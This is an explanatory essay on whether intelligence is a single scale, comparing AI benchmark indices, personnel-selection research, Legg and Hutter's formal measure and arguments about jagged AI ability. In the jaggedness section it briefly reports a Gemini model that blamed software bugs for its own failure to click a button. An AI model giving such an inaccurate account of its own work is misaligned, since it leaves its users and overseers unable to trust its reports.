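# The scalar theory of intelligence and the gap between AI benchmark scores and real-world usefulness

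## What the scalar theory claims and how AI systems are tested

The scalar theory of intelligence is the view that intelligence is a single quantity, which people, animals and machines have in different amounts. On this view, a system with more intelligence will do better at most tasks that require it, including most paid work. Critics think of ability as a profile of many strengths and weaknesses that no single number sums up well. Psychologists have argued over a version of this question for more than a century. It matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI) because people follow the field's progress largely through test scores, which are worth following only if they are related to what a system can do outside the test.

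Few people call themselves scalar theorists. The label mostly comes from critics, and "linear model" is the more common name. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define the linear model as the assumption that all intelligent beings have a place, "at least roughly and approximately", on one scale from less to more intelligent. (A blog essay, *Beyond "Is AI Intelligent?"*, calls much the same idea the "scalar conception".) Chilson and Schwitzgebel find this assumption in Ray Kurzweil's and Nick Bostrom's writing about the future of AI. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a machine that starts far below the "human baseline", matches a person, later matches all of humanity combined, and keeps improving. "Linear" refers to how systems are ordered, not how fast they improve, so someone who expects intelligence to grow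 exponentially still assumes a single scale.

Critics wrote most of the definitions, so working out who believes what takes some care. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a passage in which Bostrom puts the AI of 2014 far below people "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". This commits Bostrom only to the view that reasonable metrics agree when the gap is very wide. They might still disagree about two systems that are close in ability.

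### Three separate claims

The theory combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The ranking claim: one can order any two systems as more or less intelligent.
2. The prediction claim: one number predicts how a system will do on tests it has not taken.
3. The usefulness claim: the same number predicts practical or economic value.

A score can rank people without predicting how well they will do at a particular task. A decathlon's points total puts every athlete in order, but it is a weak guide to which finalist will throw the javelin farthest. Even a score that predicts well may not be useful for a different purpose. A chess rating forecasts results against opponents the player has never met, but it is little help in choosing someone to run the chess club.

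The weakest form of the ranking claim is almost trivially true, because averaging the results of any set of tests produces a ranking. The company Artificial Analysis does something like this with its "Intelligence Index". *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, ranks first of 74 on the index with a score of 65. The claim is more substantial if it requires that a different sensible mix of tests would give nearly the same ranking.

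The model with the higher overall score does not always lead in every field. The research institute Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score fitted to a model's results on many tests. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, broke the index down by field. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering, so a buyer who wants software written would reverse the overall order. These gaps are small, however. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the institute's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gave Fable 5.1 an overall score of 166, so its score varied between two Epoch publications by as much as the two models' overall scores differed. A theory that predicts only a rough order is compatible with closely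 ranked models changing places, but a reversal between systems that are far apart would be harder to reconcile with it.

The usefulness claim is currently under the most strain. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the ECI. That month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model, nor any of four others, met Epoch's standard for its employees when tested on real tasks from its own office. Yet when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) listed achievements that few employees anywhere could match. These included solving two open problems in black hole physics and rewriting a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 30 hours, into a form that a computer can check.

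These two facts are a difficulty for the usefulness claim but don't refute it, since the two models could be the most useful ones available and still fall short of an employee. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described an earlier round of the office test, in which Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best. Both were at or near the top of the ECI at the time, so the two rankings roughly agreed at the top. But a top score on the index doesn't show that a model can take over ordinary office work.

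### How a test produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The tester gives the model each task, applies the rule to each answer, and adds up the results. In the simplest case, every answer is right or wrong, and the score is the percentage right. A program can do the marking if the task is to solve a mathematics problem with a known answer or to write software that can be checked by running it.

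A chart or a research plan has no answer key, so Epoch's office test uses a rubric, a list of the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. The score is the share of requirements that the model's work meets, which is rather different from a percentage of correct answers. The leading models in October averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues count that as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work. They also warn against reading the score as 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones.

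Benchmark designers also have to choose the tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading. The researchers deliberately left out government and real estate to focus on fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, even though they call it bad at software engineering. Their choice of fields suits their goal, but a benchmark that weighted fields by their share of the economy would measure something else and could have a different winner.

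Most benchmarks soon become saturated, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish them. OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench, and describes all three results as the limit of what the tests can measure. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so that benchmark can still distinguish between them.

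Models can saturate a benchmark quickly, partly because of how people build benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmark makers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do, without using a human standard, and that developers sometimes train a model for the test. They add that makers often keep to tasks that are easy to grade, which leaves out much of what people do at work. Some benchmarks are also flawed. In one batch of reviews that Mantell and Stewart report, Epoch passed one benchmark, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge four more.

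### Terms from the study of tests

Psychologists developed most of the vocabulary for these questions by testing people. Two measures correlate positively when people who are high on one tend to be high on the other, as with height and weight. The correlation coefficient runs from −1 (a perfect negative straight-line relation) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1 (a perfect positive one). A positive manifold is the finding that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively. At school, it would mean that pupils who are good at mathematics tend to be above average in history, French and every other subject.

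Where there is a positive manifold, one can look for a general factor, or *g*: the single statistical variable that accounts for most of what the different scores share. A pupil's overall standing in the class is an everyday approximation. In the simplest model, the score of person *i* on test *j* is

*x*ᵢⱼ = *λ*ⱼ*g*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

where *λ*ⱼ, the loading, is the strength of the test's tie to the general factor, and *e*ᵢⱼ is whatever belongs to that test alone, luck included. If all scores and *g* are on a standard scale and the leftovers are unrelated to *g* and to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. A researcher can check a whole table of correlations against that rule.

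A general factor summarizes scores but doesn't explain what causes them. Households with big cars tend to have big kitchens and long holidays because richer households can afford all three. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that AI benchmark scores also correlate highly, even across fields that seem to have little in common, and offers two explanations. AI systems may have an underlying general ability, something like IQ in people. Or companies may work on every field before each release, perhaps by buying training data for each one, so that all the scores rise together without an underlying general ability.

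Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is said to measure. Asking children to read a familiar picture book aloud tests reading for most of them, but a child who knows the book by heart will pass without being able to read. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar point about IQ tests, on which language models (systems that learn from large amounts of text) can beat the average person. Skill at such puzzles may go along with a broader set of abilities in people, but this cannot be assumed of a machine that solves the puzzles differently. They also argue that one absurd mistake by an AI system does not prove that it has low general ability.

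Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts a later outcome, such as job performance. A driving test has predictive validity if people who pass with few faults go on to have fewer accidents. A score can forecast an outcome well without measuring what its name suggests, just as winter coat sales can forecast heating bills without measuring heating.

Jaggedness is large variation in ability across tasks that look equally hard to people. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, describes asking Fable 5.2 to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model produced a website covering the 35 major works on the reading list, and Mollick found no major errors in it. But the first version was dull, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem in minutes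 once Mollick pointed it out. He was unsure whether to blame the model's taste or the instructions, which is a common difficulty with evidence of this kind.

A messy task has missing context, unstated standards, changing conditions or no automatic check of success. Solving a crossword is a clean task, whereas planning a holiday for three generations of a family is messy because nobody writes down who cannot share a room and there is no answer key. According to Epoch AI, most benchmarks so far consist of fairly narrow tasks, though a few are much broader. In one, an AI agent (a model that takes actions on its own) owns and runs a real café.

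### What "useful" can mean

Researchers measure usefulness in different ways, and the strictest is whether an AI can finish a task to a standard that a client or employer would accept as it stands. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The highest rate was 2.5% when the benchmark came out and later reached 15.8%, with Claude Fable 5. Some of the rise may be due to the software around the model, which the testers also improved.

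Whether a model helps its user is a looser standard than whether it completes the task. Suppose a report takes an analyst ten hours, and a model drafts one that no client would accept. If the analyst can repair the draft in four hours, the model has failed the task but saved six hours. If finding and fixing the errors takes twelve hours, the analyst has lost two. Epoch AI's polling shows that most people who use AI at work still use it for only part of a task, so tests of finished tasks miss much of the present benefit. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* distinguishes trials of AI on a person's real tasks from studies of "uplift", the help that a user gets.

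Neither shows whether a firm gains. Saving the analyst six hours benefits the employer if the analyst spends them on other paid work, but may lose the employer money if it bills clients by the hour. The gain also depends on the model's price. Artificial Analysis puts Fable 5.2 at $26.54 per task on its index, and Kan and colleagues think many tasks already don't justify the cost of using the model.

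The widest sense of usefulness is output across the economy. A firm can gain by using AI to win customers from a rival without the country producing any more than before. Hong and colleagues write that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its number of benchmark victories. Epoch AI treats the link between the ECI and real-world impact as an open question, and hopes eventually to learn whether an extra point on the index at the frontier translates into revenue.

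## The case for a single scale of intelligence

### Evidence from testing people

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, a pattern called the positive manifold, and proposed general intelligence as its cause. Psychologists have since found the same pattern across many sets of tests, populations and cultures. In a typical set, one general dimension accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores. One might have expected pupils who excel at Latin to be weaker at algebra, since time spent on one subject leaves less for the other.

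Defenders of the scalar theory cite research on hiring as evidence that general intelligence matters outside of tests. In this research, psychologists compare employees' test scores with how well they do their jobs. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, summarized 85 years of it, covering 19 ways to choose employees, from ability tests to handwriting analysis. They put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. That figure comes from a study for the US Department of Labor of over 32,000 employees in 515 jobs, and it applies to jobs of medium complexity, which make up 62% of the total. The correlation was 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs and only 0.23 for completely unskilled ones, as a scalar theorist would expect if complex work takes more intelligence. Having applicants do a sample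 of the work predicted performance slightly better, at 0.54, but this only works with people who already know the job, while an employer can give an ability test to anyone.

To see what 0.51 means for an employer, take two applicants at random. If test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, the applicant with the higher score will turn out to be the better worker about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Schmidt and Hunter also give a formula for the money involved:

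gain per hire per year = *r* × *SD* × *Z*

Here *r* is the correlation, and *SD* is the standard deviation of the value of workers' output, a measure of how much workers differ. They put *SD* at 40% of salary or more. In a job that pays $40,000, a worker who outperforms 84% of colleagues would then produce at least $16,000 more a year than an average one. *Z* is how far the average score of the people hired is above that of all applicants, in standard deviations. An employer who hires the top-scoring half has a *Z* of about 0.8, so the gain over hiring at random is 0.51 × $16,000 × 0.8, or about $6,500 per hire per year.

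Researchers get the correlation of 0.51 by adjusting the observed correlation upward, to correct for unreliable performance ratings and for the fact that they can see job performance only for people a firm has hired. If the firm turned away everyone with a low score, the people it hired have similar scores and the correlation shrinks, much as height may seem to matter little among professional basketball players because nearly all of them are tall.

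Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that hiring methods predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. Their follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), explains why. Earlier researchers had estimated the adjustment from studies that tested applicants and then followed the ones who got the job. But in about 80% of studies, the people tested were already employees. Firms had seldom chosen them by anything close to the test in question, so their scores varied almost as much as applicants' scores and needed little adjustment. The new estimate of the correlation between general ability and performance was 0.31. At that level, the higher scorer is the better worker about 60% of the time, and the employer's gain in the example falls to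 about $4,000.

Studies from this century give a still lower figure. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* combines 153 samples totaling 40,740 people and reports a correlation of 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. One possible reason, which Sackett and colleagues repeat from other researchers, is that factory jobs dominated the old data. Employers now rely more on teams, so they judge performance by more than the amount and quality of a person's own output.

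In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes (2023) defend the older figure. They object that the lower estimates rely on supervisors' ratings, which can be subjective and miss what an employee knows. Reanalyzing older data, they found a correlation of 0.49 between ability and hands-on tests of the work, compared with 0.27 for ratings. They also find it odd that ability would become less predictive as jobs grow more complex. Sackett and colleagues had already pointed out a limit of hands-on tests. A soldier repairing a radio while an observer ticks off each step is probably making a full effort for a short time, whereas an employer gets the soldier's typical effort all year. The dispute remains unsettled. In *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) renewed the case for using the tests.

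Even the lowest of these estimates is above zero, which is remarkable for one short test applied to both accountants and machine operators. Sackett and colleagues still regard ability as the best available predictor of how well people learn in long and expensive training. So the usefulness claim has some truth for people. But the single number adds much less once an employer has other information. Sackett and colleagues calculated that a combination of six hiring methods predicts performance with a correlation of 0.61, and that leaving out the ability test lowers this only to 0.56. With the older estimates, leaving it out would have lowered the correlation by 0.20.

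### A definition that covers machines

Evidence about people can't by itself place a machine on the scale. Some intelligence tests include remembering lists and doing sums, which any computer finds trivial. In 2006 the computer scientists Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence in a way that would apply to anything. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and looked for what they had in common. They settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

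*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), added up over every *μ* in *E*

- *π* (pi) is the agent: a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and picks its next action.
- *μ* (mu) is an environment: a rule that sets the odds of what the agent will see next and how much reward it will get. Chess is one environment and tic-tac-toe is another.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
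- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the value the agent achieves, meaning the total reward it can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, on a computer chosen in advance as the reference machine.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ is the instruction to add up the results, and *Υ* (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

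Suppose only two environments existed, an easy game with a program of 3 bits and a hard game with a program of 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. A generalist that earns 0.8 in the easy game and 0.2 in the hard one would score 0.8/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.106. A specialist that earns 0.2 in the easy game and 1 in the hard one would score about 0.056. Legg and Hutter's real example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It played chess extremely well but could do nothing else, and chess is complex enough to have a small weight, so Deep Blue's universal intelligence is very low.

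The weights are needed because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights could not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, an intelligence test might include the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected next number is 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers and continues with 58. Someone who answered 58 would lose the mark for choosing a needlessly complicated rule. In the same way, an agent earns a high *Υ* by finding simple patterns wherever they exist.

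This is the purest form of the ranking claim, since it gives every possible agent one number. The main objection is that the number depends on the reference machine. Choosing a reference machine is like choosing a programming language, and a program that is long in one language may be short in another with a built-in command for the job. On a different machine, the hard game might take 3 bits and the easy game 5. The generalist's score would then fall to 0.05 and the specialist's would rise to about 0.131, reversing their order even though neither plays any differently.

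Legg and Hutter acknowledge this problem. They answer it in part with a theorem that changing the machine changes complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates from one machine's language to the other's. This protection may be weak, because a translator of only 20 bits could change a weight by a factor of about a million. They also suggest allowing only simple reference machines. They expect the choice of machine to make little difference for highly intelligent agents that cope with many environments, but accept that it could matter a lot for agents simpler than the machine.

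If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment, and better in some, it ranks higher whichever machine is used to set the weights. The choice of machine can change the ranking only when each agent does better than the other in some environments, and people who disagree about the scalar theory mostly disagree about such cases.

Nobody can run the measure as a test, because no program can compute the complexity *K* of every environment. Legg and Hutter propose replacing *K* with a kind of complexity that also counts a program's running time. They think an agent with a high *Υ* would be very useful in practice. This seems right for an agent that does well almost everywhere. But a law firm is far more complicated than a chessboard, so the measure would give any particular firm a tiny weight, and an agent could fail there with almost no effect on its score.

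Writers on superintelligence rely most on the idea of a scale that extends past human beings. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could then design an even better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom uses the same picture when he describes a machine that passes the human baseline and keeps going. More recently, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include Legg and Hutter, describes a "continuum of machine intelligence" running from human-level AI, through systems more capable than large human organizations, to a theoretical maximum. Good's argument doesn't need a complete scale, though, because it would work even if machines improved only in the skills that AI research requires and remained poor at everything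 else.

### Why more computing power seems to raise many abilities

The argument from scaling is about existing machines. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its prediction error measures how badly it does this. The error falls as developers use more compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training, and it falls so regularly that researchers speak of scaling laws. Genewein and colleagues call these laws highly predictive over at least a limited range, but note that simple versions sometimes break down.

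Predicting text well requires many different abilities. A model needs some geography to predict how the sentence "The capital of Burkina Faso is" will end, and arithmetic to predict the last line of a worked sum. Mistakes of either kind add to the same error, so training that reduces the error across a large and varied collection of text is likely to improve many abilities together. This happened when language models first became powerful. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes how models that had only learned to predict ordinary web text began to beat systems that engineers had built for particular language tasks. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, had no comparable breadth.

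If more compute improves many abilities together, it is natural to think of models as moving along one line. Compute is growing fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gives 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, investment grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms triple what the same compute can achieve. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold increase per year in "effective compute". They leave open whether this will produce steady or accelerating gains in ability.

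The scaling argument is good evidence that abilities have risen together, but weaker evidence of the cause, since developers may also have worked on each field separately.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI rates AI models on a single scale. Epoch AI says it created the index because models rank similarly across benchmarks. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings of models was 0.73. The median was nearly as high for pairs from different categories (0.68) as for pairs from the same category (0.79).

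Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They wanted to compare models that had never taken the same test. Schools have the same problem when two pupils sit different exams, and can solve it if enough other pupils have sat both, because those pupils' results show which exam is harder. The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is only about a fifth of all the possible pairings. They assumed that each score follows one formula:

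score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope, *α*, sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level. The function *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. With *α* = 1:

| Capability minus difficulty | Expected score |
|---|---|
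| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| +2 | 88% |

A computer estimates the capabilities and difficulties by searching for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that together most closely reproduce all the known scores.

This table uses the units of the original calculation. For the published index, Epoch AI stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150, which makes slopes per point much smaller. Epoch's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near its difficulty, while WeirdML can compare models over a wider range.

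Ho and colleagues tested how well the single number predicts benchmark scores by comparing the formula's scores with the real ones. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation. But the formula had been fitted to those same scores, so this is an easier test than predicting results on a benchmark the models had not taken.

They ran a harder check using time horizons. A model's time horizon, as measured by the research organization METR, is how long a task takes people if the model can complete it with a given probability. They fitted the relationship between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, then used it to predict time horizons for the remaining 40%. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation, while the typical single benchmark, among the 18 with enough data, accounted for 62%. Combining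 many tests therefore gave a better forecast than using one, as the prediction claim implies. Some of this success must come from the wide range of models, because newer ones tend to do better on both capability and time horizon.

The index also rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, even though the formula doesn't use compute as an input. Within families of Meta's Llama models, ten times the compute added about 0.39 units on the original scale, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This is a rough figure from three families of four models each, but it connects the index to the scaling argument.

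Epoch does not claim that intelligence is one quantity. Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully capture what a model can do, and that they assumed it could to see how far the simplest method would go. They found clear exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

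Epoch AI's *FAQ* likens the index to an IQ test and describes it as a measure of broad capability that is useful across many tasks. According to the FAQ, a score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. A specialized model may score low and still be very good in its own field, and a model trained for the benchmarks may score higher than it deserves. The FAQ also says that, in theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this assumption is more debatable. Ho and colleagues warn that benchmarks are often unrealistic and cover only part of economically valuable work. In effect, Epoch accepts a rough version of the ranking claim and a statistical version of the prediction claim, but does not commit to the usefulness claim.

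### Treating several abilities as one

A defender of the scale can give up the idea of a single underlying quantity and still keep most of the theory, because treating several dimensions as one loses little information when they rise and fall together. Physical fitness, for example, includes strength, stamina, speed and balance, which depend on different parts of the body. Yet regular exercise usually improves several of them, and a month in bed worsens nearly all of them. It therefore makes sense to say that a person is fitter than they were last year, even though fitness is not a single underlying quantity.

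AI models fit this description fairly well when the gap between them is large. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability had been rising by about 0.55 units a year on the original scale, while the top ten models at the time were all within about 0.2 units of one another. A year's progress was therefore more than twice the gap between any two of the leaders. On this view, we can safely say that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4, just as a healthy adult is fitter than someone recovering from an illness. Closely matched models such as GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 are harder to rank.

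The comparison also suggests when the scale would stop working. A marathon runner and a weightlifter train for different events, so there is no good way to say which of them is fitter. If developers specialized in the same way, or stopped improving some abilities while others kept rising, a single number would describe their models less and less well. The modest version also supports only a modest claim about usefulness. A fitter person will manage most physical jobs more easily, but a roofing company would still need to know whether an applicant can lay tiles.

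## The case that no single scale exists

People can talk about fitness as one thing because exercise tends to improve many abilities at once. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that mental abilities are linked this way across all kinds of minds. They argue that any score ranking people, animals and machines together depends on choices that someone else could reasonably make differently.

### The trouble with "human level"

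Writers who use the scale usually mark one point on it, "human level", and that point keeps moving. Chess looked like a pinnacle of human intellect until machines mastered it, and then people stopped treating it as a sign of general intelligence. The point is also vague, because almost every AI system beats people at something, and nobody has worked out how much a strength such as superhuman arithmetic offsets a weakness such as being unable to pick up a cup.

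A single scale of intelligence also takes humans as the standard. People learn language easily but find abstract logic hard, and they can hold only a few things in mind at once. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, yet nobody makes apes the standard. A person transported to the deep sea or interstellar space would fail at nearly every goal. Calling a language model stupid because it can't function in a desert without electricity would be as unfair as calling people stupid because they echolocate worse than dolphins.

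These objections alone do little to show that no single scale exists. A scale can exist even if a mark on it is in the wrong place, and an employer choosing between a person and a machine has a good reason to compare the two.

The more serious objection is to the scale itself. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. Legg and Hutter turned a similar definition into a single number, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any way of doing so is arbitrary. Suppose someone listed every type of task, gave each a weight, measured a system on all of them, and combined the results in a formula that penalized gross incompetence. The system might score 3.56, but another formula, about as plausible, would give a very different answer.

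If there were a real underlying ability, the right weights would be the ones that measured it best. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is one. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, and it isn't obvious that this skill draws on the same ability as solving verbal puzzles. But leaving it out would exclude a large part of human thinking and much of what AI researchers have tried to build.

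### One set of scores, two winners

Suppose system A scores 9, 9 and 2 out of 10 on three abilities, and system B scores 6 on each.

| Rule | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 6.67 | 6 | A |
| Third ability counts double | 5.5 | 6 | B |
| Weakest ability decides | 2 | 6 | B |

If the third ability has a weight of *w* and the other two share the rest equally, A's average is 9 − 7*w*, while B's is always 6. A leads when *w* is below 3/7, or about 43%. Someone who wants a brilliant assistant to supervise closely and someone who wants a system to leave alone overnight might choose weights on opposite sides of that threshold, and the scores give no reason to prefer either choice. Coey (2026) observes in *On Jaggedness* that some people judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst, so they reach different views of how capable it is.

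Without a choice of weights, the scores give only a partial order, in which some pairs of systems are ranked and others are not. One system ranks above another if it is at least as good at every ability and better at one or more. A system C with scores of 9, 9 and 6 ranks above both A and B, and no choice of weights can put it behind either. A and B have no ranking relative to each other. The ranking claim requires more, since it holds that any two systems can be ordered.

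### Ladders and lamp posts

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the case earlier and more bluntly in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, posted on the blog The Technium in 2017. Kelly argues that if intelligence were one dimension, we should be able to rank animals as different as a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. No one has a measurement that would do this. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns, which no person could, and a calculator is far better than people at arithmetic. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

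That doesn't follow, because a machine could lead on everything, as system C does. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) parodies this kind of reasoning by pretending to prove that no machine can ever be larger than a person. Its mock argument is that "human-level largeness" is ill-defined, since it might mean human height, volume or weight, and that any machine will surely be larger on some measures and smaller on others. The argument fails because a cargo ship is taller, bulkier and heavier than a person, so it is larger on every one of those measures. The choice of measure matters only for something like a garden hose, which is longer than a person but much lighter.

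One weakness of the comparison with size is that size has only a few measures, whereas intelligence can be measured across countless goals and environments. The more abilities are compared, the harder it is for one system to lead on all of them. Suppose two systems are evenly matched and their abilities are unrelated. With three abilities, the chance that one system leads on all of them is 1 in 4. With ten, it is 1 in 512.

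Kelly expects that no machine will ever do everything better than people, because engineers can't optimize every dimension at once and a mind built to do everything will lose to specialists. A response in the magazine The New Atlantis predicted that, if Kelly was right, a commitment to general intelligence would seriously hinder AI research. So far the opposite has happened. Developers kept building general-purpose models, which overtook specialized language systems, and one of them, Claude Fable 5.2, solved open problems in black hole physics. Trade-offs may still limit what one model can do, but a single model can already handle a much wider range of tasks than Kelly's argument suggested.

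### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel want to drop the sequence of narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence, and ask instead how much a mind resembles ours. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it acts as we do or gets its results the same way, and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. A dog is more familiar than an octopus, and AI is stranger than either.

A strange intelligence should make mistakes that people wouldn't. Researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a photograph by altering it too slightly for anyone to notice. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 showed that such programs were responding consistently to features of the image that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer this explanation to the critics' view that the programs understand nothing. People also have blind spots, such as optical illusions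 that fool almost everyone, but nobody concludes from them that humans lack general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that some silly errors don't prove a system lacks general ability, since a very capable but strange mind would still make them, and that a good IQ score doesn't prove a system has it, since a narrow mind might do well on the test. Many failures across many kinds of task would still be evidence of low ability. A hospital also has good reason to worry about a model that occasionally misreads a scan in a way no doctor would, however able the model is otherwise.

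A machine could also match people overall without ever resembling a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel credit the philosopher Susan Schneider with warning that anyone who expects a humanlike machine to arrive before a superhuman one may be caught off guard.

### Jaggedness, and how the failures have changed

The everyday evidence against a single scale is jaggedness, AI's mix of excellent and terrible work. Mollick and several co-authors coined the term "jagged frontier" for this mix in 2023, according to One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in people, but not in AI. In one of her examples, Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's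 number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. The total is 190 regardless of their size, yet in 2025 every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with such details.

Epoch AI's finding that models rank similarly across benchmarks is compatible with a good deal of jaggedness, because a benchmark score is an average over many questions. Two models could keep the same order on every benchmark while each failed unpredictably on particular questions. A reliable ranking is therefore less helpful to a user who needs the answer to one particular question.

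The typical failure has changed quickly. In the October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner described models from the year before that correctly answered about half of a set of PhD-level questions but struggled to count how many times two lines crossed. A Gemini model trying to sell T-shirts online blamed software bugs when it had failed to click a button properly. Anthropic's Claude, running a small office shop, didn't accept an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, and sold metal objects at a loss.

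Thirteen months later, Mollick wrote of Claude Fable 5.2 that the jaggedness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". From a single prompt, the model turned a small USB keyboard into a game console with six games, although Mollick knew of no public instructions for this. When told to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and planned a service that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students, but he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business.

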